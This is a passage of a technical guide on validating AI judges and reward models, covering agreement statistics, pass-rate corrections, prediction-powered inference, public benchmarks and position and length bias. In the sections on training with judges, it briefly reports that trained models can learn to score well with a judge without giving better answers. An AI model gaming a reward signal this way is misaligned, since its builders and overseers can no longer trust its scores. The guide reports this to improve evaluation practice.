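The items should be a random sample from real use. If someone picks the interesting cases, or reuses ones that already have labels, the agreement figure describes only those cases. Most corrections for judge error also assume random sampling. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free software package that draws the sample and checks whether the labelled items look representative of the rest. Additional hard cases are useful, but they belong in a separate set with its own score.

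Several people should rate each item, without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The raters and the judge should work from the same written criteria, including what to do with borderline cases. It helps to have two people try the criteria on 20 or 30 items first, discuss where they differ and rewrite the unclear parts.

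As with choosing a checkpoint, the builder uses some of the items to choose the prompt and any threshold, and keeps the rest unseen until the end. Arawjo notes that tools for building LLM judges rarely keep these two sets separate.

### Agreement on a pass-or-fail task

Suppose people have graded 200 responses, passing 160 and failing 40. The judge grades the same responses.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
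|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| People fail | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 175 | 25 | 200 |

The judge agrees with people on 165 of 200 items, or 82.5%. That sounds good until one considers a judge that passes everything, which would agree 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge gave the same number of passes and failures at random. People pass 80% of items and the judge passes 87.5%, so

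$$p_e = 0.8 \times 0.875 + 0.2 \times 0.125 = 0.725$$

and kappa is $(0.825 - 0.725)/0.275$, or about 0.36.

Sensitivity and specificity show where the judge goes wrong. Sensitivity is the share of responses that humans passed and the judge also passes, here 150/160, or 93.75%. Specificity is the share of responses that humans failed and the judge also fails. It is only 15/40, or 37.5%, so the judge misses most of the bad responses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, about 65.6%.

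| Measure | This judge | A judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 82.5% | 80.0% |
| F1 score for passes | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 65.6% | 50.0% |

The two judges have nearly the same F1 score, a common summary of how well a classifier finds one class. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends balanced accuracy over raw agreement and F1 because it doesn't depend on how common failures are. If half of the 200 responses had been failures and the judge had kept the same error rates, raw agreement would have dropped to 65.6%, while balanced accuracy would have stayed the same.

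The specificity estimate uses only 40 responses, so its 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way. A builder who cares about catching failures should therefore plan how many failures the validation set will include.

### Agreement on scores

Scores need other measures, because giving a 4 where people gave a 5 is a smaller mistake than giving a 1. For example, a generous judge might score four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5 where people scored them 1, 2, 3 and 4.

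| Measure | Question it answers | Generous judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often are the scores identical? | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | How much better than chance is that? | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa | The same, but with small misses counting less than large ones | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How consistent is a whole group of raters, even if some skipped items? | 0.71 |
| Pearson correlation | Do the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line? | 1 |
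| Spearman correlation | Do the two sets put the responses in the same order? | 1 |
| Kendall correlation | Of all pairs of responses, how many more are in the same order than in the opposite order? | 1 |

Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both compare the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

With the usual squared weights, $D$ is the average squared gap between scores. The generous judge is always off by one, so its observed disagreement is 1. For weighted kappa, the disagreement expected by chance is 3.5, which gives a kappa of 0.71. Alpha uses a slightly different expected disagreement, based on everyone's pooled scores, and works with any number of raters.

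The right measure depends on how the scores will be used. A perfect correlation with human ratings is enough for a judge that picks the best of several responses, because a judge that scores every response one point too high still picks the same winner. But if that judge had to decide which responses reach a 4, it would also pass those that humans rated 3. Builders should also check the spread of scores, since a judge can correlate well with human ratings without ever using 1 or 2.

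### Disagreement among people

Calderon and colleagues collected ten datasets in which several people rated the same items. Two raters agreed 86% of the time on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, 66% on which of two chatbot conversations was better, and 33% on how two words are related. When people rated the quality of prompts from 1 to 5, the average correlation between raters was only 0.41. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences between chatbots 68% of the time. Two people agree about as often on a similar task, so 68% is a better result than it looks on its own.

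However, a judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. If each rater departs from the majority view about 11% of the time, as estimated earlier, a perfect judge would agree with any one rater 89% of the time and with the majority of three raters about 97% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time in the study by Zheng and colleagues, so it may still have made some mistakes. Using several raters per item raises the highest agreement a judge can reach and makes those mistakes easier to see.

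This calculation assumes that every item has one right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) covers items for which a rater might consider more than one answer reasonable. Suppose 20% of raters think a comment is clearly toxic, 50% think it is clearly not, and 30% think either answer is defensible. If the raters must choose and the undecided ones split evenly, 35% say "toxic" and 65% say "not toxic". The majority label is "not toxic", although half of the raters would accept "toxic". A company that wants to remove anything half its raters could call toxic would wrongly keep this comment if it relied on the majority label.

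The problem gets worse when the judge and the people resolve their doubts differently. Both may see the same ambiguity, but if the judge usually answers "toxic" and people usually answer "not toxic", that counts as disagreement. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, choosing a judge by its agreement with forced choices gave results up to 31% worse than choosing by all the answers each rater would accept. The human side of this comparison is partly simulated, because the datasets contained only forced choices. The team tried a range of assumptions about which other answers people would have accepted, and the losses were largest where those assumptions put people furthest from the judges.

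Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" or "tie" option with clear instructions on when to use it. If that isn't possible, raters can mark every answer they consider reasonable. A team with a large set of forced choices can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample, and 100 items worked almost as well as having both for every item. These changes are easy to make before labelling starts, but they can't remove disagreement between raters who want different things.

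### The alternative annotator test

An agreement figure doesn't say whether the judge is good enough to replace a person. The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues compares the judge with each human rater in turn:

1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each item, measure how well the judge matches the remaining raters, and how well the rater set aside matches them.
3. Count the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as that rater, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge, $\rho^h$. Ties count towards both.
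4. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper.
5. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.

The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters. Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 when the judge would replace experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose that, on 100 items, the judge matches the other raters better than the rater does on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho^h$ is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge wins if $\rho^f$ is significantly above 0.65, which it is. So a judge can win against a slightly better rater. That is reasonable if the judge costs far less, but a pass doesn't prove that the judge is as good as an expert.

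The team tested six models from 2024 without fine-tuning them. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. None passed on the chatbot conversations, even though GPT-4o matched the experts' majority choice 68% of the time. That dataset had only 120 items and about two raters for each, and the test is hard to pass when there are few ratings or raters disagree a lot. The two small open models could process eight of the datasets; the Llama model passed on three and the Mistral model on one. Adding four worked examples to the prompt often helped. On a dataset of summaries, GPT-4o-mini beat none of the raters without the examples and 77% of them on average with them.

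The original test works best when the same people rate every item, which is hard to arrange for a large set. *AltRA-Test* (2026) doesn't need the same raters throughout. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether the mixed panel agrees about as well as the all-human one. About 100 items were often enough, and models passed in about half of the set-ups.

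In either test, some of the raters should be people who didn't label the fine-tuned judge's training data, because the judge may have learned the particular tastes of those who did.

### Correcting a pass rate

A judge that agrees well with human raters can still show a false difference between two systems. In simulations with scores from 1 to 5, Arawjo found that raw judge scores were most likely to do this when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect. The risk returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because such a judge has little random error but can still be biased. If it scores long responses slightly higher and one system writes longer ones, having less random error makes the false difference look more certain.

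For pass-or-fail verdicts, the validation set can be used to correct the bias. If $\theta$ is the true pass rate, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity, the judge's pass rate $p$ will on average be

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, borrow from medical testing:

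$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If the judge from the worked example passes 90% of a new system's responses, the corrected pass rate is $(0.90 + 0.375 - 1)/0.3125$, or 88%.

A two-point correction looks harmless, but the corrected rate is very uncertain. Its variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

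where $n$ is the number of new responses, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of human failures and passes in the validation set. With 1,000 new responses, the 95% interval runs from about 75% to 100%. Having the judge grade a million responses would only raise the lower end to 76%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. If people graded 200 of the new responses themselves, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points, and the builder wouldn't need the judge at all.

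The correction divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, known as Youden's J, so it magnifies errors when J is small. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For this judge it is 0.31, so every one-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes a 3.2-point error in the corrected rate.

Reusing old labels also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on the new system. If it caught only 11 of 40 failures there instead of 15, the true pass rate would be 82%, not 88%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that real judges vary this much. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one biology comparison, sharing a single set of labels between the two models led to a confident but wrong conclusion that the less accurate model was better. Fiedler recommends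 reporting J for each model, but this requires new human labels for each one, which cancels much of the labelling work saved by sharing.

### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make the estimate more precise. Suppose a system produces 2,000 responses and people grade a random 200 of them, with the results in the worked example. The judge also grades the other 1,800 and passes 90%. The estimate is

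$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{rest}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labelled}})$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the human pass rate on the labelled responses, and the two $\hat{p}$ terms are the judge's pass rates on the rest and on the labelled ones. The original method sets $\lambda$ to 1, which gives $80 + (90 - 87.5)$, or 82.5%. A later version, PPI++, lowers $\lambda$ when the judge is a poor guide to what people think. Here $\lambda$ is about 0.41 and the estimate is 81%.

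The same observed 90% gave 88% earlier because it came from a new system, and the correction treated the rise from 87.5% as a real change in quality. Here both groups of responses come from the same system, so the 2.5-point gap between them is probably chance. Using prediction-powered inference with old labels would be a mistake because, as Lee and colleagues point out, it becomes biased when the labelled and new items come from different sources. Their own correction still works as long as the judge's error rates haven't changed.

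The benefit depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With $m$ human labels among $N$ responses, the result is about as precise as having

$$\frac{m}{1 - \rho^2(1 - m/N)}$$

human labels and no judge. In the example, $\rho^2$ is only 0.14, so 200 labels are worth 230. The margin of error falls from 5.5 points to 5.2, which is hardly worth the trouble. Arawjo suggests that $\rho^2$ should be at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. If passes and failures were equally common and the judge were equally good at both, 82% agreement would be enough to reach 0.4. The example judge has 82.5% agreement and falls far short, because most of its agreement comes from passing responses in a set that is mostly passes.

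In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on votes from Chatbot Arena. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using 10% of the human votes, and verdicts from GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 on the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times with different samples and calculated 90% intervals.

| Method | How often the interval contained the true win rate | Average width of the interval |
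|---|---|---|
| Judge verdicts only | From 0% to almost 100%, depending on the pair and the judge | – |
| Correction for judge error | 100% | 76–96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | Slightly over 90% | 35–44 points |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 27–30 points |

PPI++ clearly did best of these methods. But the 10% samples held only 41 to 49 votes, and the usual formula gives an interval 24 to 26 points wide from that many votes without a judge. The judges therefore seem to have added nothing, which isn't surprising with J between 0.14 and 0.46. A fine-tuned judge that agrees closely with human ratings on its own task could do much better. The builder can check this by calculating $\rho^2$ from the validation set before paying for more labels.

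### When failures are rare

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools that millions of teachers use. It runs 21 judges on the tools' output, each checking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in distress or giving away answers. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost everything the judges flagged turned out to be fine. The judges are prompted closed models. The team considered fine-tuning open models but thought the benefit too uncertain. A fine-tuned judge would face the same problem with false alarms.

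If a share $\pi$ of responses are failures, and the judge flags a share $s$ of the failures and a share $f$ of the good responses, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

If one in 1,000 responses is a failure, and a judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of good responses, about 9% of the responses it flags will be failures.

MagicSchool ran 21 judges on 2,482 test cases with invented prompts and ordinary responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were right. Because every judge read every case, the false flags made up less than 8% of all verdicts. Raw agreement with human ratings could therefore have been above 90% even though almost every flag was wrong.

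The team made three changes. It chose a judge model separately for each kind of failure. For most kinds, it also ran the judge up to five times and flagged a response only if every run returned "fail", stopping at the first "pass" to save money. It also rewrote many of the rubrics to flag only clear failures. The old flattery rubric, for example, failed a response with three phrases of praise close together, so it also failed warm but useful feedback. The new one requires at least five such phrases and praise that visibly crowds out the teaching.

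After these changes, 43 of the 88 flags (49%) were right. Most of the improvement probably came from the rubrics. For three of the judges, the team at first changed only the number of runs, and going from one run to three cut flags by about 40%. Many false alarms therefore recurred in every run. The readability judge still runs only once, yet its flag rate fell from 11.3% to zero.

The 49% overstates the judges' accuracy in some ways. Thirty of the 43 correct flags came from the judge for malformed or cut-off responses, and the other 19 judges were right on only 13 of their 58 flags. The team also tuned the judges on the same cases it used to measure them. It checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the drop from 4,002 flags to 88 makes it manageable to read them all.

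A judge can raise fewer flags by missing more failures, so Rohlfs and colleagues also tested the judges on 570 severe failures written for the purpose, between 12 and 79 for each judge. The final versions caught all of them. With only 12 cases, however, a perfect score is still consistent with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. The set also has no moderate or borderline failures, so it is unknown how many of those the stricter rules now let through.

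A builder can partly check a judge by having people label every response it flags and a random sample of those it passes. If they find no failures among 300 passed responses, the failure rate among all passed responses is probably below 1%. But if only 1 in 1,000 responses is a real failure, a sample of 300 would usually contain none even if the judge missed every one. At that rate, the only affordable check is to test the judge on deliberately written failures, which should include mild as well as severe ones.

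The check against human ratings also needs repeating whenever the judge changes, even if the change came from the vendor. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day, although the products' answers hadn't become less accurate. Keeping an open judge's weights fixed prevents unexpected changes like this.

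## Public test sets and what their scores predict

Papers on judges usually report scores on a few public test sets. These sets define a correct verdict in different ways, so the same judge can do well on one and badly on another.

### What counts as correct

In MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built, the correct verdict is the one people gave. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), introduced a much larger set of this kind, the preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It has 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users on answers from 20 models. GPT-4o, the best single judge in the original study, matched 67.7% of the votes, excluding ties. Even a perfect judge would fall well short of 100%, because the voters disagree with each other.

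*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using questions with checkable answers. The team had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each of the 350 pairs has one right and one wrong answer, both by GPT-4o, so writing style reveals little about which is right. The pairs cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), maths (56) and code (42). The team also removed answers that a program had marked wrong only because of their format, since a judge could have spotted those without checking the content.

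A judge sees each JudgeBench pair in both orders and gets no credit if its two verdicts differ, so random guessing earns only 25%. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt, well above that baseline, although Tan and colleagues call its score no better than guessing. The early fine-tuned judges did badly even against the 25% baseline, with JudgeLM 7B scoring 25.1% and Prometheus 2 7B 34.9%. The company Skywork later tuned a judge from Llama 3.1 8B that scored 53.4%, up from 40.9% for the untuned model.

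JudgeBench mostly measures whether a judge can solve the problems itself. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and, with a better prompt, judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. The pairs are also unusually hard to judge for the model that wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% on a second set made from its own answers.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs that tests whether a judge can reject a polished answer to the wrong question. In each pair, one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The team took 100 pairs from existing datasets and edited them until one response was clearly better. The other 319 are designed to mislead the judge. For the largest group of these, the team found a similar but different instruction,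 had a strong model or a person answer it, and paired that answer with a weaker model's answer to the real instruction. Experts agreed on the correct verdict 94% of the time.

GPT-4 scored 93.5% on the ordinary pairs and 73.1% on the misleading ones. Telling it to prioritize the instruction raised its score on the misleading pairs to 80.8%. ChatGPT did worse than chance on the misleading pairs, partly because Zeng and colleagues had dropped the pairs it mostly got right.

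### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 combines several of these ideas. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In every domain except Ties, the evaluator must pick the one right response out of four. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users, whereas the first RewardBench reused prompts from other tests. Scores are about 20 points lower than on the first version. The last two columns compare Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, a scalar reward model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a prompted judge.

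| Domain | Prompts | Fault in the wrong responses | Source of the labels | Skywork | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | Two language models that agree | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Break a rule such as "no letter u" | A program | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 183 | Wrong answer | Majority vote, checked by hand | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Comply when they should decline | GPT-4o with rubrics, checked by hand | 96.7 | 88.1 |
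| Focus | 495 | Answer a slightly different prompt | The way the responses were made | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong, where several answers are right | Checked by hand | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

A typical Ties question asks for a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on ranking every right answer above every wrong one, and the rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. An evaluator that gives "red" 8, "green" 7 and a wrong answer 3 does well, because the gap of 4 is wider than the spread of 1.

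The overall score gives each domain equal weight, so one precise-instruction item counts about three times as much as one Focus item. Few users need that exact mix. Skywork's model has a higher average than Gemini but scores 12 points lower in maths. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Nathan Lambert, one of the benchmark's makers, recommends looking at the "dimensions that matter most" to the user instead of one overall score.

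### Current scores

Skywork's 84.1 was the highest score in the benchmark's paper, and few later papers report a comparable figure. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* still used that model as a strong baseline. The model averaged 85.6 across RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 83.8 for a 32B judge with generated rubrics.

Some higher figures come from an easier version of the test. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each item into three pairs, so guessing earns 50% instead of 25%, and uses only the maths and safety domains. *R-Align* (2026) also tests judges on pairs and reports 87.9% for an untuned Qwen3 14B. That looks better than Skywork's 84.1, but the judge has to win all three comparisons to pick the right response out of four. If its errors were independent, it would do so only

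$$0.879^3 \approx 0.68$$

or 68% of the time. Errors tend to fall on the same hard items, so the real figure is probably higher, but the two scores still can't share a ranking.

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues published a broader test of 21 untuned judges with up to 2.8 trillion parameters. On held-out pairs from 17 public datasets, the judges matched the labels only 66.5% of the time on average. Eleven of the datasets use human or AI preferences as labels, so differences in taste probably explain part of the shortfall. But when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response had the more correct final answer only 66% of the time.

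### Picking the best of several answers

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts how well it chooses among several answers to a question. Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question from seven tests of maths, code, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 scalar reward models then chose the answer it rated highest, and the team scored the chosen answers. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87.

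The factuality domain predicted the results best overall, and the maths domain predicted maths and code results especially well. Focus and Ties predicted them less well, probably because none of the seven tests requires those skills. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, as it did in the comparison of 40 base models. A builder can therefore trust a 15-point gap on RewardBench 2 more than a two-point gap.

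### Training another model

The same scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning poorly. In the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, the benchmark identified the worst reward models but could not rank the decent ones, and whether the reward model and the policy shared a lineage mattered more than the score. Other benchmarks did no better. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) even found a negative correlation between accuracy on RewardBench 2 and improvement from reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the prompts used for training was a better predictor.

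One likely reason is that an evaluator selecting from 16 finished answers has no effect on what those answers say, whereas in training its scores change what the model writes next. After a few hundred training steps, the evaluator may be grading text unlike anything in the test set.

Frick and colleagues had nine scalar reward models each choose preferred and rejected answers to the same 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set of choices. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The best copy scored 1216 and the original Llama 1178, which means the copy would win about 55% of votes between the two. Only four of the nine copies were clearly better than the original.

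Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted this ranking fairly well, with a correlation of up to 0.77. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories was a slightly better predictor than its average accuracy. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ranking. But the comparison covered only nine reward models, so the true correlation behind the 0.77 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 was also the best result among the many measures the team tried.

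There is less evidence on judges that write text, but it supports the same conclusion. *R-Align* compares two judges with similar benchmark scores, Qwen3 14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train the same Qwen3 8B model. The model kept improving with Qwen3 14B as the judge, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B, even though its rewards rose steadily in both runs.

### Judges that reason and judges that don't

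*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* has the most detailed experiment of this kind. The team had gpt-oss-120b score responses from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples, and tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7B to 14B as judges. They used SFT to train the non-reasoning judges to output only the score. They trained the main reasoning judges, which went up to 8B, first to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then with reinforcement learning.

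The judges then supplied the rewards for training three chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Throughout training, gpt-oss-120b scored the chat models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b (Krippendorff's alpha, times 100) and the final score of the chat models trained on its rewards.

| Judge | Agreement | Chat models' final score from gpt-oss-120b |
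|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, RL only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, RL only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, copied then RL | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, copied then RL | 89.3 | High |

A builder who chose a judge by its agreement with gpt-oss-120b would have picked the wrong one. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement and still failed. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement but had opposite results. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

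A model can learn to score well with one judge, and with similar judges, without giving better answers, so a high final score doesn't establish that the chat models' answers were better. The experiment does show that agreement on a fixed test set did not predict even the score from the judge that had supplied the labels.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about reasoning. They trained Qwen3 judges of 0.6B to 14B to compare short stories, using the verdicts of a tuned 32B judge as the standard. The 32B judge was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size. But when the team used the judges to train story-writing models, the judges that wrote only a verdict produced better models in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to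 the 32B judge.

Differences in setup may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only with reinforcement learning (RL), with no reasoning from the 32B judge to copy, and RL-only reasoning judges also failed in the earlier study. The 32B judge wrote only a verdict, which may have favoured judges trained the same way. The tasks and training algorithms also differed, and a smaller check with another judge was inconclusive. It is therefore still unclear whether a judge should reason when it supplies rewards. Both studies found that a judge that is more accurate on a fixed test can be worse to train with. Raychev and colleagues saw this even within a single training run, where some intermediate checkpoints of a 4B judge trained better writers than the more accurate final one.

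Experiments like these cost too much for most builders. The March study used up to 64 A100 GPUs for about 120 hours per run, or roughly $15,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A short trial is cheaper but can miss late changes. In the March study, some chat models' scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then increased sharply.

### Contamination and tuning to the test

A test set becomes less informative once its items, or close copies of them, get into training data. Tan and colleagues suspect this happened to the reasoning part of the first RewardBench. The best model scored 97% on that part, while top reward models reached only 64% on JudgeBench. Some RewardBench items come from PRM800K, a set of graded maths solutions that many teams use for training.

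Builders can also overfit a benchmark without training on its items, by keeping whichever data and settings raise the score. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes a 27B model that ranked first on RewardBench, and states that it was unclear whether such scores reflected overfitting or better rewards. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, the Llama copy trained with that model scored 1173, no better than the original. Malik and colleagues found another sign of overfitting. Scores on the two versions of RewardBench matched more closely for their own reward models, which they had not tuned towards the first version, than for other teams' models.

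Some teams tune on the benchmark openly. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties, uses 100 items from each of the other five domains to develop its written guidance for judges, and tests on the remaining 1,263. This fairly tests whether the guidance works on similar questions, but the result doesn't belong in a table with scores from judges developed without the benchmark. Together AI's comparison with GPT-5.2 had the same weakness.

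A benchmark can also contain a pattern that reveals the correct answers. Cao and colleagues had judges compare responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity and detail, and learned from labelled examples how much weight to give each quality. With these weights, several judges agreed almost perfectly with the labels on their RM-Bench pairs, because the right and wrong responses differ clearly in style. A judge trained on similar pairs could learn the same pattern and score well without detecting the errors that RM-Bench is meant to test for.

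New test items are the best protection against inflated scores. PPE can be updated with fresh votes at any time, and a builder can apply the JudgeBench method to any new set of questions with checkable answers. If a judge scores 85% on the public pairs and 70% on new ones of similar difficulty, the public score is probably inflated.

### Using public scores to choose a judge

Even a clean public score reflects questions and standards that someone else chose. The 14B M-Prometheus judge, for example, lost accuracy on RewardBench as it improved at ranking translations. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for evaluators meant to reflect individual users' tastes. A test built for that purpose predicted the results of selection and PPO better than general benchmarks did.

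Public sets can still rule out weak candidates with little effort, provided their labels suit the job. JudgeBench is a sensible filter for a judge of maths or code, LLMBar for one that checks whether answers follow instructions, and PPE's votes for one that should predict what chatbot users like. RewardBench 2 is the best-supported choice for a scalar reward model that picks among finished answers. The final choice should depend on how the candidates do on human-labelled items from the builder's own task. If the judge will supply rewards for training, people should also compare answers from the model before and after that training, without knowing which is which.

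## Biases and how they are measured and reduced

A judge can pick the wrong response because it doesn't know which one is right or because something irrelevant sways it, and only the second is a bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a question about decimals. One response correctly gives 0.9 as greater than 0.11, while the other gives 0.11 as greater "according to the *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy* (Vol. 4)", a book that doesn't exist. A judge that picks the second response may be swayed by the citation, or it may be unable to compare decimals.

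To separate a judge's bias from its ordinary mistakes, a builder can start with pairs of answers that people have labelled and add one irrelevant feature, such as a fake citation or a confident tone. The builder then counts only the pairs that the judge got right before the change. If the judge got 400 pairs right and the citation flips 60 of those verdicts, the bias affects 15% of them. Some verdicts also change when a judge runs twice on the same pair, so the builder should rerun the unchanged pairs and subtract the share of verdicts that flip.

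### Position bias

Position bias is the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual test is to swap the order of the two responses, as when measuring consistent accuracy. Suppose a judge gives these results on 100 pairs.

| Verdicts over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Right both times | 70 |
| The first response both times | 20 |
| The second response both times | 6 |
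| Wrong both times | 4 |

On the 26 pairs where the verdict follows position, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. Its average accuracy is therefore 70 + 26/2, or 83%, while its consistent accuracy is 70%. A test that used only one order per pair could give an accuracy anywhere from 76%, if the better response always came second, to 90%, if it always came first.

An undecided judge would split those 26 pairs about evenly. A split as uneven as 20 to 6 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so this judge leans towards the first response.

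Position bias used to be very large in some models. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), three models chose between news summaries. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed the choice 25% of the time for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2 7B.

Newer models show less position bias, though the improvement may be smaller than it seems. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five prompted models that had not been tuned as judges on pairs of identical responses. The share of first-place picks never exceeded the share of second-place picks by more than four points. But identical responses are an easy case, because the judge can see that they match and call a tie. On real pairs from MT-Bench, Soumik ran each judge in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of pairs,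 and on 12.5% when the prompt also asked for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning. Soumik attributes the drop to fewer verdicts changing with the order.

Recording a tie when a judge's verdicts differ between the two response orders can help or hurt, depending on whether the labels allow ties. On MT-Bench, where people could vote for a tie, it raised all five judges' agreement with the human votes by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, where one response is always better, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points. Averaging the probabilities from both orders avoids these forced ties.

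### Length and formatting

Longer responses are often better, so a judge that prefers them isn't necessarily biased. The test has to change the length and keep the content. Soumik took 50 responses and had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand each to nearly three times its length without adding facts. The right verdict is a tie. The same idea works for formatting, with one version in plain prose and the other in markdown, the simple markup behind headings, bullet points and bold text. The bias score is

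$$b = P(\text{judge picks the longer or formatted version}) - P(\text{judge picks the other})$$

A judge that picks the longer version 30 times and the shorter one 8 times, with 12 ties, scores 0.60 − 0.16 = 0.44.

| Prompted judge | Length | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
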